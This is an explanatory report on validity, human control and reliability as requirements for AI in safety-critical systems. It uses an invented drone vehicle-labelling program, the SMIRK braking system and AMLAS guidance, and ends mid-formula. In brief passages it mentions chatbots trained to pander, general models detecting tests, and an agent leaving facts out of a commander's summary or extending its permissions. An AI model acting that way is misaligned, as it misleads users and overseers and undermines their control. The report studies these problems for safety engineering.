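# Validity, human control and reliability as requirements for AI in safety-critical systems

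## What validity, control and reliability mean

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment. This definition comes from *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, engineering and medicine. The definition covers flight controls, car brakes, ventilators, reactor shutdown systems and missile guidance. Engineers have worked on such systems for decades and have made some fields very safe. According to the National Academies, at the 2022 accident rate, a person who took a commercial jet flight every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

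Companies, hospitals and armed forces now want to put artificial intelligence (AI) into systems of this kind, and an AI system whose errors can kill has to meet three demands. Validity means that its written requirements describe the behaviour people want. Control means that people can correct or stop it while it is running. Reliability means that its predictions are right often enough, within limits that its users know. A system can easily meet one of these demands and fail another, although people often group all three under words such as "safe" or "trustworthy". The remedies also differ. Better training does not fix a badly written requirement, for example, and a stop button is no help when nobody notices the error.

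### Verification, validity, security and control

This report takes its meanings of validity and control from *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), an article in *AI Magazine*. The article divides the ways an AI system can fall short of what its builders wanted into four areas of research, and summarizes three of them with a plain question each. Over 8,000 people signed an open letter based on the article.

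Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity means that a system that meets its requirements also has no unwanted behaviour or consequences ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means preventing outsiders from deliberately manipulating the system. Control concerns what people can do once the system is operating ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

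A requirement is a statement, written during design, of what the system must or must not do. Verification compares the finished system with that statement, and validity compares the statement with what people want. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with almost the same two questions in 1984, long before the 2015 article. Russell and colleagues add control, and their question about it assumes that the builders have already made a mistake and that the system is already running.

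*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors and with Russell and Tegmark on its steering committee, keeps three of the four ideas but orders them by the stages of a system's life. The stages are to specify what the system should do, validate the specification, build the system, verify it, and then control it in use. Validation therefore comes before verification, and security is not a separate stage. "Control" there has the broad engineering sense of regulating a running system through monitoring and intervention, so an automatic filter on a chatbot's answers counts. The 2015 sense is narrower because it requires people who can notice, correct or stop what the system does. A run-time monitor, a separate component that watches the system and triggers a fallback when some limit is passed, can help those people,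 but it gives them control only if they can act on its alarm.

Security falls under these three requirements because an attack does its damage by undermining at least one of them. For example, a doctored image makes a model's predictions less reliable, and a jammed radio link takes control away from the operator.

### Reliability as a number

Reliability is not on the 2015 list and comes from older branches of engineering. Its standard definition, given in the entry *reliability* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions. The interval can also be a number of operations, as for a switch, or a distance, as for a car. The conditions include how people use the item, the stress on it, its surroundings and its maintenance.

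Engineers turn this ability into a probability, R(t), the chance that the item performs as required from the start until time t. They usually work from the failure rate, λ, which is the number of failures per unit of time. For systems that people can repair, as IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body, explains, one divided by λ gives the mean time between failures. If the failure rate stays constant, then

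R(t) = e^(−λt)

A pump that fails on average once in 1,000 hours has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through a 10-hour job, but only about a 37 per cent chance of running for 1,000 hours without a failure. These figures assume a constant failure rate. Many products fail more often when new and again when worn out, so the assumption fits only the long period in between.

According to SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, a reliability figure must be accompanied by the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale. A claim that a model is "95 per cent accurate" does not specify most of these. Operating conditions matter even for software, which does not wear out. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because of specification and design errors in guidance software that its builders had reused from the Ariane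 4, as *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) recounts.

How reliable a system must be depends on how much harm a failure would cause and who would suffer it. Safety engineers use the term "tolerable risk" for the combination of frequency and severity of harm that society accepts in a given setting. The National Academies point out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

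### How the three demands come apart

The main weakness of reliability as a measure of safety is that a system can perform "as required" even when the requirement is bad. In an example that Russell and colleagues take from a textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible. It will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again without malfunctioning, because it was required to collect dirt when it should have been required to keep the floor clean.

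NASA had a costlier failure of this kind in 1999, when the Mars Polar Lander was destroyed during its landing attempt. Engineers knew that the touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this, according to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents*. The most likely explanation is that the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut the engines down while the craft was still in the air. Running the same program again under the same conditions would have produced the same result. ISO, the international standards body, calls this a systematic failure. According to the ISO text that IADC's *Random Failure* reproduces for the drilling industry, a systematic failure occurs with a probability of 1 whenever certain conditions are met, whereas an individual random failure is unpredictable, though the rate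 of such failures may be predictable.

A sensible requirement can also meet a system that is not up to it. Project Maven, a US military programme, set out to find objects in drone video by machine learning. One week into combat trials, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which relies on reporting by Defense One, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with an accuracy of about 80 per cent. Correct identification was a reasonable thing to ask for, and the algorithm failed to deliver it about one time in five. (The figure belongs to the programme's early history and is no guide to present systems.)

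The third case, a drifting contact mine, involves no computer. It explodes when a ship touches it, as the navy that laid it intended, and it may do so very dependably. But the navy cannot call it back, even when the current carries it into a neutral shipping lane, where nobody wants it to explode. The Hague Convention of 1907, in the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anti-personnel mines on land have the same defect for longer, since they stay active long after a war has ended, as the International Committee of the Red Cross reminded governments in 2026. They are a less clear example of a pure control problem, because they also have a validity problem from the day they are laid: they explode under a child's foot as well as a soldier's.

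### Why learned models differ from written software

Ordinary software consists of rules that a person wrote. If a valve must close above a certain pressure, a programmer writes a line of code that closes it, which a reviewer can find and a tester can check against the requirement. In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of writing the rules themselves. They might collect a hundred thousand pictures of vehicles, each labelled by a person, and feed them to a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. They also choose a "loss function", which measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. A training algorithm then changes the numbers a little at a time to reduce the loss. Because nobody writes down what a truck looks like, a reviewer who opens the finished network will not find a line that describes one.

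The National Academies describe several resulting difficulties. Training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training pictures would not guarantee good performance on new ones. Engineers cannot trust the model on inputs that its training data did not cover, but they have trouble determining where that coverage ends, partly because many projects use data collected for another purpose. The model also has no dependable way to flag unfamiliar pictures. The underlying problem is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

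On ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, the National Academies count an error rate of 5 percent as excellent, while established methods for safety-critical software can bring the failure rates of critical subsystems below one in a billion. These figures differ by a factor of fifty million, but the comparison is rough because the first counts errors per picture and safety standards of this kind usually count dangerous failures per hour. One misclassified picture also need not bring down a system that takes many pictures and has other sensors. Still, the National Academies consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and conclude that designers must plan for substantial uncertainty in the model's outputs.

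A learned model's errors are also hard to classify as either of ISO's two kinds of failure. A typical image classifier gives the same answer each time it receives the same picture, so its mistakes are systematic. Over a varied stream of pictures, however, they look random, and testers can compute an error rate, which depends on both the model and the stream.

Validity also becomes harder to achieve, because the labels and the loss function act as the actual requirement, even when they differ from the design document. For example, developers who use users' approval as a stand-in for users' good when training a chatbot can end up with one that panders to each user's opinions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* links such behaviour to mental health crises and even suicide.

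### A program that labels vehicles

An invented program, with invented figures, can illustrate these ideas. A drone films a road. The program draws a box around each vehicle in the video, labels it "military" or "civilian", and attaches a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. A person in an operations room looks at the picture and confirms or rejects the label, and only confirmed labels go further. Similar real systems, which do far more, include the Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as an output of Project Maven.

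Suppose the requirement is that, in daylight and dry weather, with a specified camera at a specified height, the program must label at least 97 in 100 vehicles correctly and no more than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as military. The weather, camera and height are part of the operating conditions, which also include the places, targets, users and opponents for which the designers built and tested the program. Normal behaviour is whatever the requirement permits within those conditions, so it includes some errors. If 2,000 civilian vehicles pass under the drone in a day, the program may label 20 of them as military and still meet the requirement.

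Its reliability is best measured per vehicle rather than per hour. It may work well in July and fail in the first snow, which is a simple example of distribution shift. Its confidence figures also need to be checked separately for calibration. About nine in ten of the labels given 90 per cent confidence should be correct.

If a military ambulance drives by, the program labels it "military", which is correct and meets the requirement. But the law of war protects medical vehicles, and an operator who reads "military" as "lawful target" will wrongly conclude that the ambulance may be attacked. More training pictures would not help, because the problem is the choice of the two labels.

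Besides a reject button, control requires somebody who notices when the labels have gone wrong, can switch the program off, and can withdraw labels that other units have already received.

### In the loop and on the loop

The operator of this program is "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each action. A small design change would put the operator "on the loop", where the system acts unless a person intervenes. For instance, the label might pass to the next unit after 20 seconds if nobody has rejected it. The two designs can look identical on the screen, but if the operator does not respond because they are overloaded, asleep or cut off by a broken link, the first system waits while the second proceeds.

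Russell and colleagues mention both arrangements as possible forms of meaningful human control, especially over vehicles and weapons platforms, but don't choose between them. Car makers use a finer scale, the levels of driving automation, which the National Academies summarise. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver stays engaged and ready to take over, which is close to being on the loop. At Level 3, the driver may disengage but must respond when the car requests it. Neither military term fits Level 3 well, because the car initiates the handover. At Level 4, the car needs no human intervention within a predefined domain.

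Neither position guarantees control. A person who confirms hundreds of labels in a shift may begin to confirm them out of habit. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine misses. An operator in the loop with this bias still signs off on the machine's output but provides very little control over it.

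### The kinds of evidence

A laboratory can test whether the vehicle program gets 97 labels in 100 right, but not whether "military" was the right word to ask for, or whether an operator at the end of a night shift will press the reject button. Choosing the right word calls for argument because, as Russell and colleagues observe, nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check a requirement against. Argument can expose a bad requirement but cannot supply an error rate. Statistics and mathematical proof can put limits on error, but only under stated conditions and relative to the requirement as written. Military and civil rules show what institutions demand of builders and commanders, but not whether they comply.

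Laboratory tests count a model's errors on data that somebody selected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the most general models can now often detect a test, which makes the results less trustworthy. Experiments on human supervisors study the operator, usually with volunteers who know that nobody will die if they choose badly. Records from hospitals, roads and aviation come from real use, but they contain only what someone noticed and wrote down. Investigations of military incidents come closest to the drone operator's situation. There are few of them, and because they start from cases that ended in disaster, they can explain how a failure happened but not show how often the same system worked.

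## How design requirements define normal behaviour, and how they can be wrong

To judge whether a system is behaving normally, engineers need a written description of what it should do. Safety engineers start from the harm the system could cause and work towards requirements that a tester can check. The National Academies list eight steps in a typical safety assessment, from hazard analysis to certification, and defining behaviour is one of the early ones. Machine learning adds to the work because someone must also decide what the training data should contain. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets out a method for doing this.

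Six steps turn the drone program's list of harms into a usable definition of normal behaviour. All figures for the drone program below are invented. For comparison, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a full derivation for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses radar, a camera and a neural network to recognise pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

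### From harms to written requirements

The derivation starts with a list of harms. Engineers often use guidewords, which are short prompts for imagining how a function could go wrong. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, gives a typical set, including "none", "too late", "as well as" and "opposite". For the drone program, "opposite" could mean a family car labelled "military", which could lead to an attack on civilians. "None" could mean an armoured vehicle with no box around it, which could surprise friendly troops. "Too late" could mean a correct label that reaches another unit after the vehicle has driven off and a bus has taken its place. No guideword leads directly to the ambulance that the program correctly labels "military", so the team needs somebody who knows the law of war.

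The team then judges how bad each harm is and whether anyone could still prevent it. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian is deadlier, but the driver can still brake. Braking for a "ghost", a pedestrian who isn't there, can also kill, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The drone operator can see and reject a false "military" label, but has nothing to reject when the system draws no box around a vehicle.

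The second step is to state the operating conditions. SMIRK's are very narrow: a single-lane country road, clear weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Its developers chose ideal conditions so that they could complete the safety argument. The drone team might specify dry weather, the sun at least 20 degrees above the horizon, one type of camera at 2,000 to 3,000 metres, paved roads in a named region, and trained operators on shifts of up to four hours. It must also include a guess about how opponents will behave, for instance that they may park under trees but will not disguise military trucks as delivery vans.

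SMIRK as a whole has one behaviour requirement, which is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers turned the "if" into a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision, and the "only if" into a requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The drone program must put a box around every vehicle and label only military vehicles "military". Because of the ambulance, it also needs a third label, "protected or unclear", which holds a vehicle's record until a second person has looked at it.

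Even short requirements are hard to get right. IET gives the example "A vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light", which looks unambiguous but does not allow for a broken signal or a police officer waving the car through.

### Thresholds, data and limits

The fourth step sets thresholds, because a tester needs numbers. So far, the drone program has been required to get at least 97 in 100 labels right and to label no more than 1 in 100 civilian vehicles "military". Suppose 2,000 civilian and 20 military vehicles use the road each day. A program that labelled every vehicle "civilian" would be right 99 per cent of the time and would meet both thresholds without ever finding a military vehicle. The team therefore also needs a limit on misses, say 5 in 100 military vehicles.

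The limit on false alarms is also too loose. If the program wrongly labels 20 civilian vehicles "military" each day and correctly labels 19 military ones, about half of its "military" labels are wrong. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would cut the false labels to two a day, or about a tenth of all "military" labels. For marked ambulances the team might want a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it would then need to find enough pictures of ambulances to test that.

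The AMLAS guidance warns against relying on a single measure for this reason, and points out that errors differ in their consequences. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is worse than misreading it as 30 mph. To set thresholds, it suggests looking at the performance of existing systems, safety standards and the views of experts and users. SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy, a figure that its developers took from a worked example in AMLAS and then checked in simulation to confirm that it served their purpose. Because one missed frame matters little at ten frames a second, they also required that, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, SMIRK miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

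The fifth step turns all this into requirements on the training and test data. AMLAS asks for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the drone team, relevant pictures come from the right camera at the right height. Completeness is harder because there are so many combinations of conditions. Twelve vehicle types, six road surfaces, five sun angles and four degrees of tree cover make 1,440 combinations, and 50 pictures of each would come to 72,000. Accuracy depends largely on the people who write the labels. AMLAS cites a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors after three specialists resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. As a warning about balance, it cites a model for detecting kidney failure for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. A separate team should collect the final test data and hide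 them from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to those pictures.

The sixth step sets the limits at which a monitor or a person must step in. The drone program must stop labelling when the altimeter or the clock shows that it has left its operating conditions, or when a separate detector classifies more than 5 per cent of vehicles as unfamiliar over ten minutes. The altimeter is a more trustworthy trigger than the detector because, as the National Academies note, a detector that relies on machine learning also makes errors. The shift leader must suspend the program if operators reject more than a quarter of a day's "military" labels, and must be able to withdraw a label from other units within two minutes.

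People who will use the system can help set such limits. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* gives the example of an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care, where clinicians need a manual override and enough alerts to keep them aware of what the pump is doing, but not so many that they stop paying attention.

The drone program's normal behaviour now includes up to two false "military" labels on an ordinary day, instead of twenty.

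### Two ways a verified system still fails

Russell and colleagues write the result of a successful verification as a theorem: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. In symbols,

φ ⇒ ψ

For the drone program, φ contains the operating conditions and ψ contains the behaviour requirements and thresholds. Nobody can currently prove such a theorem for a large neural network that recognises vehicles, so engineers have to rely on tests. The form is still useful because it separates what the builders assume from what they claim.

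A proof that a system meets requirement ψ covers only environments in which assumption φ holds. If φ is false, the system may violate ψ even though the proof is correct. The probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss fits this pattern. Its software was safe only if a touchdown signal meant that the lander had touched down, and the unfolding legs made that assumption false.

An opponent can break φ deliberately. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) notes that any attack on a formally validated system has to contradict at least one of its hypotheses, which makes the list of hypotheses a good guide for attackers. For example, an enemy who learns that the drone program was never tested on disguised trucks can disguise a truck with a van's bodywork.

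A verified system can also fail because ψ is the wrong requirement. The robot vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt and collects it again does so on an ordinary floor with working sensors, so φ holds and only ψ is at fault. Even the corrected requirement, a clean floor, is incomplete because it doesn't rule out knocking over a vase while cleaning. In a real case of the same defect, an American health-care algorithm predicted patients' costs when its users wanted to know how ill the patients were.

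The two failures can combine. Russell and colleagues note that in some cases satisfying the requirement ψ does harm only when the assumption φ is false. Suppose the drone program must label every vehicle within two seconds. This requirement is sensible in clear air, but in fog the program can meet it only by guessing.

Verified software can still have faults, because the specification can be wrong or the proof can depend on unverified parts. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers have proved mathematically that most of it is correct. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), the problems people have found were all in the specification or in unverified parts that the proof assumes are correct. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found errors in the specifications of code that had already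 passed verification. For example, one rule for a valid block of memory checked the length of the contents instead of the capacity.

The φ and ψ analysis shows where a verified system can fail, but not how often real systems fail there. Bug counts from a few programs do not give that rate either, because researchers chose the programs and counted only the bugs they found.

### Why nobody can verify the specification

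To prove that ψ is right, the builders would need to compare it with a formal statement of what people want, and nobody has one. The drone team could try to write one, perhaps as a formula that gives the number of lives lost for every combination of vehicle and label. They could then prove that the requirements match the formula, but somebody would still have to judge whether the formula captured what people want.

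The check on ψ therefore depends on human judgement and on how well engineers organise it. The AMLAS guidance names two common methods: experts review the documents, or engineers build a simulated system that obeys the requirements and observe its behaviour. SMIRK's developers held formal inspections, in which each reviewer read the requirements alone before the group went through them together. This led them to add requirements to recognise pedestrians whatever their size and appearance. Yet SMIRK's recognition requirement still covers only upright people. The component could fail to recognise someone who had collapsed on the road and still meet its requirements, even though no driver would consider that normal behaviour.

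The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement between them as a sign of validity. Agreement is useful evidence, but it is weak if the teams share a background, because they could all miss the same requirement, as when three groups of image analysts all forget the ambulance.

Software can now do much of the work of writing specifications. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that generated formal specifications for 48 existing software systems and found 249 bugs in those systems. The tool's developers had reported 89 of the bugs, and the systems' developers had so far confirmed 68. Confirming a bug still requires people who know what the system is for.

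The source of a specification also makes a large difference. *FM-Agent* (2026), which uses a language model to reason about large programs, found 339 bugs in one compiler when it derived specifications from the top of the program downwards, but only 57 when it derived them from each function's code alone. This is probably because a specification inferred from what a program already does tends to include the program's mistakes.

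### When the data are the specification

Learned models have a similar problem. The National Academies explain that training examples take the place of a written specification for a learned component. These examples are always incomplete because nobody can collect one for every possible input. Safety then depends on the model treating a new input much as it treats the training examples it falls between, and some learning algorithms do this poorly.

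The examples can also specify things that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If most of the military vehicles in the drone team's pictures were on dirt tracks, the data contain an unwritten rule that a vehicle on a dirt track is probably military. The program could pass every test on pictures from the same collection and then label a farmer's lorry as military.

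The AMLAS guidance uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and the explicit requirements that developers can build and test against. A human analyst uses a great deal of unstated knowledge to interpret the word "military", and a developer who replaces the analyst with an AI system has to put that knowledge into requirements or data. Relying on data leaves fewer requirements to write, but the data contain few examples of the events that matter most for safety, because those events are rare.

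Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, ask what anyone can verify a system against if it has no explicit specification. One answer is to keep both the written thresholds from the fourth step, which set how often the program must be right, and the pictures, which give it examples of right answers. A tester can check the program against the thresholds only by using pictures that somebody has labelled. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, a 2023 article by the engineer M. L. Cummings, cites a review of ten major datasets that found an average labelling error of 3.4 per cent. With an error rate that high in its test pictures, the drone team could not check a limit of 1 in 1,000.

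The National Academies attribute the gap between learned components and safety-critical standards partly to how learning algorithms handle rare events. Safety engineers try to remove uncertainty and keep a system within the conditions they designed it for. Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error, which makes them more accurate on common cases but less accurate on rare ones. A detector for unfamiliar objects is reliable only to the extent that its training data varied in all the ways that future objects will, and nobody can test whether it did before the system goes into use.

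As a remedy, the National Academies propose starting with a catalogue of scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each. "Ambulance in a military convoy" would then have its own error limit and its own supply of pictures, so an average would not hide errors on it. They also want an "outer loop", in which engineers collect examples of anything new the system encounters and retrain it. These are a committee's recommendations, and the catalogue still depends on people to think of the scenarios. But a catalogue does reveal a forgotten case sooner, because a reviewer can read it more easily than a hundred thousand pictures.

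### Requirements about people and upkeep

Cummings argues that engineers need to write requirements about the people around a model, as well as thresholds and data requirements for the model itself. Otherwise, she argues, they overestimate what the AI can do and leave a "latent functionality gap", where a person suddenly has to take over without the time or means to do so. Her example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The designers had chosen not to alert the safety driver when the vision system had difficulty identifying an object, and had given the car no way to detect a distracted driver.

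She proposes fourteen things to consider when writing requirements, including where the AI is brittle, what new tasks its failures create for people, how time pressure affects people's decisions, and whether helping to detect attacks would overload them. Most are instructions to investigate something, so a tester could not check them as written. The drone team would have to turn "consider the influence of time pressure" into a limit on how many labels one operator handles in an hour.

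Cummings also lists eleven needs under what engineers call "ilities", properties such as usability and maintainability that concern how well a system can be used and kept running. Three of her headings are traditional. Under usability, she wants users to be able to see the AI's limits. Suitability covers what else an AI failure would harm, and sustainability includes retraining and a register of incidents.

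The two new headings are auditability and passive vulnerability. Auditability means that people can regularly inspect the data and models for bias and for signs that the world has changed since training. Cummings suggests that a model trained on old images might label a school as a weapons facility. Passive vulnerability is exposure to small changes in the surroundings that exploit a model's weaknesses, such as the bit of tape on a speed limit sign that caused a Tesla to go 85 mph instead of 35. Auditability helps people notice when φ has stopped being true, and an opponent can exploit passive vulnerability to make φ false easily. Cummings gives reasons for these requirements in a perspective piece but does not test whether they prevent accidents.

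### Arguing that the requirements are complete and valid

Nobody can prove that requirements are right, so safety engineers defend them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Each case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute them directly.

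The templates call for evidence that requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Well-defined requirements are, among other things, unambiguous and testable. To argue for completeness, the team shows that the requirements cover the relevant laws and policies and every hazard on its list, usually with a table that links each hazard to the requirements that address it. Bloomfield and colleagues use "valid" more narrowly than Russell and colleagues do, to mean that meeting the requirements brings the risk down to a tolerable level and as low as is reasonably practicable.

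The templates also require the team to list in the case any "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might not hold, and to answer them. Bloomfield and colleagues collected defeaters at workshops with outside experts. One is that nobody can identify every hazardous event, for which they suggest searching for accident sequences in simulation. This helps, but a simulator without ambulances will never produce an accident with one. Another is that a person who reviews the machine's decision may be swayed by it, for which they suggest operator training, extra checks and clearer displays. They advise the team to consider not deploying the system if it can find no practicable way to reduce the risk.

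A safety case can still rest on wrong requirements. The AMLAS guidance explicitly assumes that the safety requirements handed down from the wider system are correct, and leaves it to that system's safety case to justify them. A team could therefore follow AMLAS and build an excellent argument on a hazard list that omits the ambulance. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), which extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error, notes AMLAS's emphasis that safety arguments are meaningful only within the wider system and its context.

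Another weakness of AMLAS, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), is that it concentrates on development. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds a run-time monitor to check that the assumptions made during design still hold. Such a monitor can warn the drone operator that φ has failed, but it does not help with a bad ψ, because a program that follows the wrong requirement in perfect weather does not trigger an alarm.

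### Systems without a fixed task

The drone program has one job, whereas a language-model agent can search, write files and send messages as well as chat, and it takes on whatever task a user types in. A sceptic might say that such a system has no normal behaviour to define, since nobody can list the harms of an unknown task or set an error threshold for "be helpful".

This is largely right about good performance, but designers can still specify what the agent may touch and what it must never do. Kroll and Berzins describe claims in which designers set bounds and show that any behaviour within them will be safe, however the system arrived at it. IET describes an AI assistant that approves requests automatically, with a layer of fixed rules to stop it from approving safety-related activities without human oversight. For systems that change quickly as they learn, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest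 a "behavioural envelope", a set of tolerances where the system connects to everything else. Prohibitions are also common in specifications of ordinary software. Over 99 per cent of the conditions that *Specula* generated were safety properties, which state that something bad never happens.

Suppose the drone team adds an agent that reads a week of labels and drafts a summary for the commander. It may read the archive and write to one folder, but it may not contact other units, change a label, delete a log entry or extend its own permissions. Ordinary software can block each forbidden action without determining the agent's goal.

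The bounds cannot prevent every failure. "Do not mislead the commander" is also a sensible prohibition, but no simple rule can recognise a breach of it, and the agent can leave the ambulances out of a summary without exceeding its permissions. The bounds also depend on assumptions. If another program automatically forwards everything in that folder, the agent can contact other units just by saving a draft. Kroll and Berzins concede that claims of this kind rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate and may change over time. Designers can reduce the risk by granting fewer permissions, but the agent can then do less.

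## The argument for human control after deployment, and the objections

Limits on an AI system's permissions can block harmful actions that its designers foresaw, but nobody will foresee all of them. This is the main reason for wanting people who can correct or stop the system once it is in use. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) cites the ICRC's conclusion that states broadly agree on keeping human control over the critical functions of weapons. The disagreements are about what such control requires and whether people can exercise it.

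### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. The written requirements are incomplete.
2. Testing leaves an unknown number of errors.
3. Conditions change after testing ends.
4. Some faults will therefore appear for the first time in use.
5. Somebody must therefore be able to notice such a fault, judge how serious it is, and act before it does harm.

Suppose the army in the drone program's region lends fifty lorries to an aid agency after a flood, and the agency fills them with flour. The program labels them "military" because they look military. The team wrote no requirement about borrowed lorries and tested the program on no pictures of them, and the loan began after testing ended. An operator who has heard about the loan can reject the labels the same afternoon, while the developers might need weeks to collect pictures and retrain the program.

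The three premises are hard to dispute for a learned model that works outdoors and among people. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, bases its concern about autonomous targeting partly on the third premise. The premises are weaker for a system with a small, closed set of inputs, because engineers may be able to test every input.

The final step is the most open to doubt, because people are not the only safeguard against faults in use. A run-time monitor reacts faster than a person and never gets tired, but it does not help when the requirements have a gap. It would therefore raise no alarm about the flour lorries, though an operator who knows about the loan could.

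The final step also assumes that the person will notice a useful share of the faults, usually be right about them, and have time to act. Most objections to human control are objections to one of these assumptions. If an assumption is false for some system, the faults remain, and the people responsible have to restrict the system more tightly, accept the harm, or leave the system unused.

### What people need in order to intervene

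To exercise control, a person needs information, time, competence, authority and a working means of intervention. Lacking any one of them can be enough to lose control.

The drone operator needs to see the video as well as the label, and to know things that no camera shows, such as the loan of the lorries. Missing information can lead people to make mistakes even when no AI is involved. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them from the US Army's research laboratory, describe the battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, when communication between units broke down and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake.

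People can use information only if they have time to take it in. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that unexpectedly hands full control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver can turn the wheel but has no chance to work out what is happening on the road.

Competence includes knowing where the system is weak. An operator who doesn't know that the drone program performs badly on vehicles parked under trees will not check those vehicles more carefully. Authority has to exist in practice as well as in the rules. If the rules let operators reject any label, but their commander reprimands anyone who slows the unit down, they will soon stop rejecting labels.

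The means of intervention has to match the fault. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It adds a condition called "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A reject button lacks that capacity once the wrong label has reached other units, so the drone team also required a way to withdraw labels. Chin and colleagues also list interventions that fail because they come at the wrong time or place.

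They define control more broadly than Russell and colleagues do, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, a commander could keep control of a mission without being able to steer any particular drone in it. Every off switch could also work while a commander who relies on wrong labels fails to protect the civilians on the road. This helps show why the switch shouldn't be treated as the purpose of control, though an operator still needs one when a program is faulty.

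### Limits set beforehand and control during operation

People can also exercise control before a system starts. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", which they exercise as it arises. Prior control usually consists of limits on area, duration and type of target. A commander might restrict the drone program to labeling vehicles on one road for six hours, and bar it from forwarding any label for a bus. The 1907 rule that a drifting mine must become harmless within an hour is a limit on duration.

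People who set limits in advance have time to think, but they know less about the situation the system will encounter. Those who intervene during operation can know much more if the information reaches them, but they may have only seconds to use it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

One of their examples shows how much the late adjustments can matter. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. A limit on area or target type would not determine which option to choose, because the choice depends on who is in the building at that moment.

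It can be hard to tell whether a machine is carrying out a human decision or making its own. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo that hits its target only carries out a decision people made at launch. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. People decide less of what a machine does when it has to interpret more of their instructions.

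Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe another form of control, control by design, in which people rely on careful engineering and testing to make the system behave as they intend. This works only if the designers got the system right, so it does not answer an argument that starts from the designers' mistakes. A limit on area or duration, such as a six-hour limit, restricts the damage even if the designers made mistakes.

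### How much a reviewer can catch

A short calculation gives the effect of adding a reviewer. If a system errs in a share p of cases, and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the share of cases that remain wrong is

p(1 − d)

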